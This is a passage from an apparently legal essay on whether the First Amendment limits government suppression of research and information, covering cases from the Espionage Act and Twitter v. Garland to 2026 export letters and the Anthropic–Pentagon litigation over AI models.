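Prosecutors have mostly used the Espionage Act against officials and contractors who leaked secrets. In 2005 they charged two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, under it with passing on defense secrets they had heard from an official. Judge T. S. Ellis held the next year that the act could constitutionally apply to people without security clearances. But he required prosecutors to prove that the defendants acted in bad faith and knew both that the information was closely held and that disclosing it could harm the country. The government dropped the charges in 2009, before trial.

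A 2019 indictment charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, with seventeen violations of the Espionage Act. Three of those counts concerned publishing documents that named people who had helped American forces. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, was sentenced to the time he had already served in a British prison, and went home to Australia. He told the judge he had believed the First Amendment protected what he did. Because he pleaded guilty, no American court ruled on that claim, and his plea sets no precedent for other publishers.

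The government can use the threat of prosecution to discourage publication without bringing charges. In *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?*, the legal scholar Abel describes how the journalist James Bamford obtained 250 declassified pages about illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency. After a change of administration, the Justice Department reclassified the pages, and officials threatened him with the espionage statute unless he returned them. He published the material in a book and was not charged. Abel found respectable arguments that such a prosecution could succeed and that it could fail, and concluded that prosecutors could bring one despite serious First Amendment problems.

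All three disputes arose from the government's own secrets. A prosecutor who charged someone for publishing a company's own measurements would first have to show that the Espionage Act covers those measurements, and the defendant would obviously rely on *Heine*.

### Twitter's draft report

The FBI can demand customer records from communications companies with a "national security letter." It can also get surveillance orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), usually from a special court. Companies that receive either must generally keep it secret. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, companies wanted to show their users how often they received these demands, and in early 2014 the government let Facebook, Google and three others publish their totals as broad ranges.

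Twitter wanted to be more exact. On April 1, 2014, it sent the FBI a two-page draft "Transparency Report" covering the second half of 2013. Bress (2023), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, listed what it would have disclosed:

- the actual number of letters and FISA orders, including zero if that was the number;
- the number of each in ranges of 100, beginning with 1–99;
- the combined number in ranges of 25, beginning with 1–24;
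- a comparison of these ranges with the broader ones the government allowed;
- a comparison of Twitter's totals with those of the other five companies;
- a description of Twitter's overall exposure to surveillance.

The FBI took five months to tell Twitter that the numbers were classified, even as fractions or percentages. It would let Twitter say that surveillance affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued about four weeks later, in October 2014. In 2015 Congress wrote a version of the government's bands into law. The widest band covers 1,000 requests and the narrowest 100, and each company's lowest band starts at zero. A company that uses bands of 500 and has received no letters must report 0–499, so readers cannot tell whether it has received any.

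### Strict scrutiny, and a win for the government

The government asked for a test easier than strict scrutiny, and Twitter asked for a harder one, the "extraordinarily exacting" standard it drew from the Pentagon Papers case. Judge Daniel Bress, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, thought the court had settled the matter in an earlier decision about individual national security letters. That decision had treated the gag as content-based, applied strict scrutiny and dismissed the argument for a stricter test as "meritless." An AI company in California that invoked the Stewart test would have to explain why this precedent did not apply. Its best answer would be that the precedent concerned people the government had asked for information.

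Nobody disputed that national security is a compelling interest, so the court had to decide whether the redactions were narrowly tailored. Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, said in a public declaration that exact numbers would show when the FBI was paying more or less attention to Twitter and what types of information it was collecting. Terrorists and spies could then judge which services were safe to use. If Twitter won, other companies would publish too, and the combined numbers would give "a comprehensive picture." Twitter objected that the government had to judge its report individually. Bress replied that officials could do that and still consider the effect of other companies publishing their own numbers.

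The panel said its conclusion rested principally on classified declarations, which Twitter could not read. Twitter's lead lawyer had passed a background check, but the FBI decided that he had no "need to know." In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers could read the secret evidence, though their clients could not. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the public declarations alone were enough, because courts owe "significant weight" to the government's factual findings on national security.

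EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security." The criticism has merit, because the numbers were more than nine years old by the time the appeals court ruled. The government feared that an adversary might combine them with other companies' numbers to choose a safer way to communicate. Under Justice Stewart's wording, that is hardly direct or immediate damage. Because the court applied strict scrutiny but deferred to the executive on the facts, the government had a much easier task than it had in 1971.

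### Whose numbers they were

Twitter also argued that the scheme lacked the Freedman safeguards, which require a censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. Bress held that the safeguards did not apply, reasoning that they exist to control officials who review what people want to say, while Twitter was barred only from disclosing information it had received from the government in a confidential process.

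He relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court let a judge forbid a newspaper to publish information it had obtained through pretrial discovery. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that Florida could not stop a grand jury witness from revealing his own testimony after the jury's term had ended, because he had a right to tell the truth about information "he acquired on his own." It left in place the state's ban on revealing another witness's testimony.

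Twitter therefore had to bring the lawsuit itself, with no fixed deadline for a decision. Bress thought it had still received enough process, because the FBI had reviewed the draft and met with the company, and the government bore the burden of proof in court. He pointed out that Twitter, unlike a theater owner with one film, could apparently afford a lawsuit. The federal appeals court in New York had held in 2008 that the safeguards do apply to gags on individual letters, so the courts disagree. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the company, by then renamed X Corp.

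Even in Twitter's case, the line between received and acquired information is not perfectly clear. Twitter counted the letters itself, and the trial judge had remarked that advance review of "metadata compiled by a recipient" closely resembled the film censorship in *Freedman*. But Twitter had letters to count only because the government sent them. Anthropic's 26% came from the company's records of its own work, so it is like the witness's own testimony in *Butterworth*. A result that a company learned from a confidential government test of its model would be closer to Twitter's numbers.

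Twitter got fewer procedural protections because of where its numbers came from, but that does not explain why it lost under strict scrutiny. A government lawyer would try to reuse the strict scrutiny part of the opinion. He could argue that a rival could tell from a series of monthly acceleration figures whether American laboratories are speeding up, and could learn much more from several laboratories' figures together. That argument would be weaker than the one in Twitter's case, because judges had reason to believe the FBI about its own surveillance, while officials have no inside knowledge of what a foreign laboratory would do with a percentage that an American company had measured.

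### Gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol made with a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take the files down because it considered posting them an unlicensed export under ITAR, the arms-export rules. Defense Distributed sued in 2015.

In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export rules that kept the company Defense Distributed from posting files for 3D-printed guns online. Two of the three judges held that the public interest in national security outweighed a temporary loss of the company's rights, because the government could not recall the files once they were online. They did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented, objecting that the majority had barely looked at the First Amendment question.

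The federal government agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the files go online, but a group of states sued and blocked the agreement. In 2020 the government moved most non-military firearms from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce normally does not restrict published software, but it made an exception for gun files posted online in a format ready to load into a printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This exception is narrower than the 1996 one for encryption software because it depends on whether a machine can use the file immediately.

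New Jersey meanwhile made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers, and Defense Distributed's challenge to that law produced the most important recent ruling on code. On February 12, 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the First Amendment covers code only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use communicates ideas. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, discusses the ruling under the heading "A New Test and a New Obstacle." If the code is purely functional, the court applies no First Amendment test.

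In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score and concluded that all source code was protected. Krause rejected the comparison. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use, while code can make something happen merely because someone wrote it. She thought an aeronautical chart was a better comparison. An earlier court had likened such charts to a compass and contrasted them with a book about mushrooms, which it considered pure thought and expression.

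The company lost because its complaint described a mixture of files, from machine-ready designs to plain text about gun laws, without giving enough facts for a court to tell which were expressive. The trial judge explained what was missing and offered a chance to add it, but the company refused. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for code, depending on how expressive judges find it. The ruling does improve their chances in states where no appeals court had said code could be speech. Compared with *Junger*, though, it is worse for anyone who publishes software, because the publisher must now prove that people read it.

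Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more." New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to, which usually means at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25. In early December, the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case. If the justices take it, they could settle when computer code counts as speech.

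### Stagg and the public sources

Stagg, a New York law firm that advises exporters, raised Heine's question under the arms-export rules. It wanted to teach and publish with unclassified technical data gathered from public sources, and feared that doing so without State Department approval would be illegal. In *Stagg v. State Department*, a trial judge in Manhattan refused in January 2016 to suspend the licensing rule while the case went on, and an appeals court affirmed that December. Like the Fifth Circuit, the courts found that the public interest in national security outweighed the speaker's interest at that early stage. No court struck down the rule in the years of litigation that followed.

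In the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases, the government had to justify its request for a court order stopping publication. When a licensing rule is already in force, a cautious speaker stays silent and asks a judge to suspend the rule. The speaker is then the one requesting an extraordinary remedy, and the judge can refuse without deciding whether the restraint is lawful. This gives the government a reason to prefer licensing rules to injunctions.

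### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research never reached an American court. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately changed the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health had helped fund the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

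In December 2011 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity issued a nonbinding recommendation that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and the mutations. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to health scientists who needed them, but no such system existed. Also, because the withheld methods would not have counted as published, sending them to a foreign laboratory could have required an export license that the full paper did not need.

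In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board reversed its position and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export license before submitting his final version, and he applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether such a license could be required.

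American officials had leverage because they had funded the research, but they still relied on persuasion. The board's reversal also bears on how much weight a judge should give an early expert warning. If a court had enjoined publication of the papers in December on the board's advice, the board would have changed its advice before most appeals could be heard. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan for oversight of dangerous virus research that receives no federal money, and to propose legislation wherever their existing powers fell short, which implies that funding conditions leave a gap in oversight.

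Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous results secret voluntarily. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues, beginning in 1940, withheld papers on nuclear fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made an incorrect measurement of graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The episode is good evidence that withholding a single measurement can matter. But Szilard's group was small and agreed on who the enemy was, and the competing AI companies of 2026 may find such agreement harder.

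### Facts as speech

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) makes it difficult for an official to argue that a number is merely data and therefore not speech. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, so that salespeople could not use them to market brand-name drugs. The state compared the records to an ordinary commodity. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six justices, answered that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech," and that facts are the starting point for much of the speech that advances knowledge. The Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and marketers.

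In her gun-file opinion, Krause read *Sorrell* narrowly, calling Kennedy's sentence dictum because the Court had found the law invalid even assuming the records were a mere commodity. Her reading is fair, but it matters little for a sentence like "Claude leads 26% of our research," because a company's public statement about its own work is speech with or without *Sorrell*. The case is more useful for raw material, such as a dataset of what a company's AI agents did each day.

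Mark and Scher suggest that a court might treat research in a commercial laboratory as less protected than academic research. *Sorrell* weighs against this view because the companies that won were selling data for profit. A company's published finding also does not become advertising merely because the company hopes to attract investors.

### Deference to predictions of harm

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach a Kurdish and a Tamil organization how to use international law and petition the United Nations peacefully. The State Department had listed both organizations as terrorist groups, and a federal statute made it a crime to give them "material support," including training and expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the statute as applied to this teaching.

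Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's claim that the statute regulated only conduct, because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said, and in particular on whether it taught a specific skill or drew on specialized knowledge. Roberts therefore applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. This part of the opinion helps researchers, since explaining a technique teaches a specific skill, and officials would find it hard to call that conduct.

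In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the government's prediction that training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful advocacy would free up resources for violence and give the groups legitimacy. He refused to require "hard proof," reasoning that officials must often act on incomplete information to prevent harm. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to an attack. The Ninth Circuit cited *Humanitarian Law Project* when it deferred to the FBI's account of the facts in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023).

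In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), Chief Justice Roberts limited the ruling to speech coordinated with, or directed to, a listed foreign group. He wrote that the Court was not suggesting a ban on "independent speech" would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech benefited terrorists. An AI company that trained the engineers of a sanctioned Chinese laboratory would be in roughly the same position as the Humanitarian Law Project. A company that published the same material for everyone could rely on what Roberts wrote about independent speech, though Congress has never passed a statute aimed at independent technical publication that would test it.

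*TikTok v. Garland* concerned a law that would ban the app from US app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold its American operations. Congress feared that China would collect data on the app's 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. It found that Congress would have passed the law because of that concern alone. The Court again gave substantial weight to the government's informed predictions about a foreign adversary.

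The justices emphasized that their decision was narrow, and they relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, praised both that choice and the Court's refusal to rely on the fear of manipulated content. He also doubted that the law was content-neutral. An administration that wanted to restrict AI publications would likewise look for a purpose unrelated to the message. It might find one for restricting software that a foreign laboratory can run, but not easily for restricting a published percentage, which can do harm only through what readers learn from it.

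The Court lowered the test again in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas required websites with large amounts of sexual material to check visitors' ages. The six justices in the majority applied intermediate scrutiny even though the law depends on a site's content, reasoning that minors have no right to see the material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two others, thought the law was content-based and needed strict scrutiny. The majority's reasoning concerns speech that a state may lawfully keep from part of the audience. True figures about AI research are not in that category for any American reader, so *Paxton* gives officials little help in suppressing them.

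## Government controls reach AI models, 2025–2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights. Over the next two years the Trump administration dropped that rule, cut off two of Anthropic's models by letter, asked another company to limit a release, and tried to shut Anthropic out of government business. These measures all concerned who could use, buy or receive a model and did not forbid anyone to write about AI research, so they are relevant to publications about research acceleration only by analogy.

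### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule mostly concerned chips, capping how many advanced ones companies could ship to particular countries. It also added model weights to the list of controlled items. A company would have needed a license to send most foreign recipients the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The department left out published weights because its regulations exclude published software and technology.

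Because of that omission, the rule did not raise the hardest First Amendment question. A company that privately sends weights to one foreign customer is in much the same position as Edler, an aerospace company that helped a French firm make missile parts. In 1978 a federal appeals court accepted licensing for dealings of that kind. But a company that posts its weights for everyone is addressing the public, as Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption program.

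Companies never had to comply with the rule, and later accounts disagree about when it ended. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced it in a press release. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes only a policy of not enforcing the rule. This is the most accurate account, because the department did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The rule was therefore still formally in force when the department took its first action against particular AI models.

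### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Effective immediately, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer the models or to give any foreign person access to them. "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are, so it included some of Anthropic's own engineers in the United States.

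Americans were still allowed to use both models, but they lost access too. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality on short notice, it turned the models off for everyone within hours.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The department uses it to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a license for something, without proposing a rule or inviting public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The public had only Anthropic's description of this letter until Bloomberg published the text on June 16.

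The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the facts were still unclear.

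Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay saying that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The letter contained no such protection. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and urged Congress to write a proper framework if Washington intended to switch models on and off.

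### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let it require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision fits the letter badly, because the letter required a license for every foreign national, whether a Canadian accountant or a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent."

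Both provisions apply to exports, and a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer probably has not received one. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if the department already had that power.

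Commerce could answer that access to a model lets people copy it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review replied by comparing access to a model with access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The comparison works well for foreigners in the country but less well for users elsewhere, because sending a controlled program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. Even so, users abroad receive only the model's answers, not the program.

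The department's case was much stronger for employees who had direct access to the weights. Rozenshtein called weights "the actual technology item itself." But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect hardly anyone outside the company, and it might lock out the researchers needed to fix the flaw. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

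Rozenshtein also considered whether the government could treat a model's answers as the export. An answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might count as controlled "technology." Lutnick did not use this theory, which would have raised a more serious First Amendment problem than the theory he chose. Requiring a license for answers would mean requiring one for explanations that people read, which the Supreme Court treated as speech in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

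The letter did not restrict what people could say about the models. Anthropic and its foreign engineers could still describe what Fable and Mythos did, publish test results and criticize the government. Any effect on research publications was indirect, because researchers who could not use a model could not report new measurements of it.

### How access came back

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using, in the letter. By July 1, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article, the department had reversed the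 ban on Fable too.

The general public therefore lost Fable for a little less than three weeks. Officials and the company settled the matter without a judge approving the ban or its end, and the government never had to prove that the flaw was as serious as Sacks had said.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

On June 23, while the ban on Fable was still in force, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the letter, arguing mainly that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. This was a sensible argument because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution.

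Legion came closest to a free speech argument when it claimed that Fable and its answers are "informational materials." The term comes from the Berman Amendment, which limits the President's power to impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress passed the amendment to keep sanctions from blocking trade in books, films and similar works. An AI model's answers to a lawyer's questions arguably resemble a reference work more than a machine part.

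But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which, unlike the sanctions law, has no Berman Amendment. Legion could argue that Congress would not have wanted officials to use one statute to block information they must leave alone under another, but a judge who keeps to the text would probably reject that argument.

The department reversed the ban within eight days of the complaint, so the judge may never rule on the claim. A lawsuit can sometimes continue after officials stop the challenged conduct, because they might resume it, but Legion would have to persuade the judge that there was a real prospect of the department reinstating the ban. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended similarly, after the government changed its rules.

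### The unpublished release framework

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed the executive order asking developers to share certain new models with the government early. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement and gave national security agencies until August 1 to produce a framework for these voluntary reviews. The administration had still not published it in the autumn.

Outsiders know about the arrangement from the order and from company statements. On June 26, a second developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners," whose identities it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown did not name the company, but it was evidently OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote days later about restrictions on its GPT-5.6 model. The company described the limited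 release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases."

Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how officials decide which models to delay, how long a delay can last, or what happens to a developer that refuses. Nothing public suggests that the framework restricts what companies may publish about their research. But a company could agree to keep a reviewer's findings confidential, and that agreement might also be secret. Courts would scrutinize such a promise much less strictly than an order, as they have done with the secrecy agreements of CIA officers.

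The company said it had received a request, while Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the administration had "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6. Whether it was a request or a restriction matters under the First Amendment.

### When a request counts as censorship

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not ban a book or punish a bookseller. It wrote to distributors on official stationery, listing titles it found objectionable. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein, stopped selling the listed books and returned his stock to the publishers.

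Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them, eight to one. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could have ignored. Justice William Brennan answered that people "do not lightly disregard" an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution. He concluded from the notices' practical effect that the state had set up a system of prior restraint with no hearing and no judge. Eight years later, the Court quoted this opinion's "heavy presumption" against prior restraints in deciding the Pentagon Papers case.

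*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same idea to a regulator who had not asked anyone to stop speaking. Maria Vullo supervised insurers in New York. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court let the NRA's suit proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, and that an official may not punish a speaker indirectly by pressuring the companies it depends on.

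To tell persuasion from coercion, Sotomayor considered the official's power over the listener, what the official said, and how the listener reacted. Even after the ruling, the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

By these measures the June 26 request looks coercive. The Commerce Department had extensive power over the company's exports. By Sacks's account, it had also asked Anthropic two weeks earlier to fix or withdraw a model and had cut the model off when Anthropic refused, which a developer receiving the next request would have had in mind. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and a company that releases a model in stages may not be giving up any speech. The cases would apply far more directly if an official with the same power asked a laboratory to hold back a report on how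 fast its research was accelerating. The laboratory could then sue even without having received an order, but it would have to be willing to make the conversation public.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

The government had already punished Anthropic once that year, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it did so because of what the company said. The facts come from Judge Rita Lin's August 27 opinion, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

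American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

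The private negotiations were polite, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In public, Amodei wrote a long essay and spoke to *The New York Times*, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

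The next afternoon, Trump wrote on social media that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated three days after the announcements. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

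More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It sued on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26.

### The retaliation ruling

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had done, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The burden then moved to the government, which had to prove that it would have responded the same way without that motive, not just that it could have.

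The government argued that Anthropic had only taken a position in a contract negotiation, which was not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing in public about the limits on military AI, and people may speak about matters of public concern even when they have a contract at stake. She cited *Vullo* to show that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who worked in AI told her that the measures were already chilling professional debate about the technology's risks.

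She had unusually direct evidence of motive. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. But the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, while praising Claude and granting clearances, and had recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and stopped relying on that risk. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

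Lin also refused to apply *Pickering* balancing, the more lenient test for restrictions on the speech of government employees and contractors. An agency that cancels a contract is acting as a customer, but an order that forbids private companies to deal with Anthropic on unrelated matters exercises the government's power over the public. She added that Anthropic would have won even under *Pickering*, because the measures went far beyond any risk Claude might have posed. She wrote that courts owe the executive deference on national security, but that this does not require them to abandon their own role. At the hearing, a government lawyer had declined to say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

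Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and misused Section 3252, a procurement statute concerning sabotage by "an adversary." She left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. She did not decide whether Claude or its answers are speech, or whether the government had discriminated by viewpoint, because the retaliation finding was enough.

The ruling for Anthropic comes closer than any other so far to addressing government pressure on what an AI company says. It protects a company from punishment for its opinions about AI policy, and the same reasoning would also protect a company that published unwelcome figures about its research. But Anthropic won largely because officials had put their motive in writing. Retaliation would be much harder to prove if an agency quietly let a contract lapse and had prepared a plausible memo beforehand.

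### The second court

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

The court based its decision on the wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product and does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions," but thought the act depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic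 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears.

The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, which included retaliation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas concluded that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a risk. This must be a reporting error, since that would have been a reason to join the majority.

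The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Lin reviewed two social media announcements and a designation under a narrow statute. The Washington court reviewed a formal decision that was made under a broad statute and limited to Pentagon work, and it said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. The retaliation findings are harder to reconcile, because the same official made both formal decisions on the same day, in the same dispute. A company facing both precedents would have to expect that a broad enough statute can give officials a lawful reason for an action they may also want to take as punishment.

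Neither case was over by late November. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal from the March injunction until the Washington court ruled. Lin's August order made the relief permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California some weeks later, when the government's usual 60 days to appeal had not yet run out. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided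 with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Are model weights speech?

No court has decided whether a developer has a First Amendment right to publish model weights. The Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights, and the June letter concerned models whose weights Anthropic had not published. If a future rule covers published weights, the government will probably begin with Rozenshtein's 2024 argument that there is no general right to distribute them.

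He accepts that source code can be speech when programmers write it for one another to read. But a training process, not a programmer, produces weights, and even an expert who scrolls through the billions of numbers will not find an idea that somebody meant to convey. People download weights to run them. On this view, weights are closer to a machine part than to a cryptographer's program, so the encryption cases don't help a developer much even where they are still good law.

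The word "general" in his title leaves room for exceptions. Some researchers study weights to find out how a model represents a fact or why it misbehaves, and they may publish altered weights so that colleagues can check a finding. They could probably show that this use of the weights communicates ideas, as the federal appeals court in Philadelphia required for gun files. A company that released the same file as a product would have more difficulty showing this.

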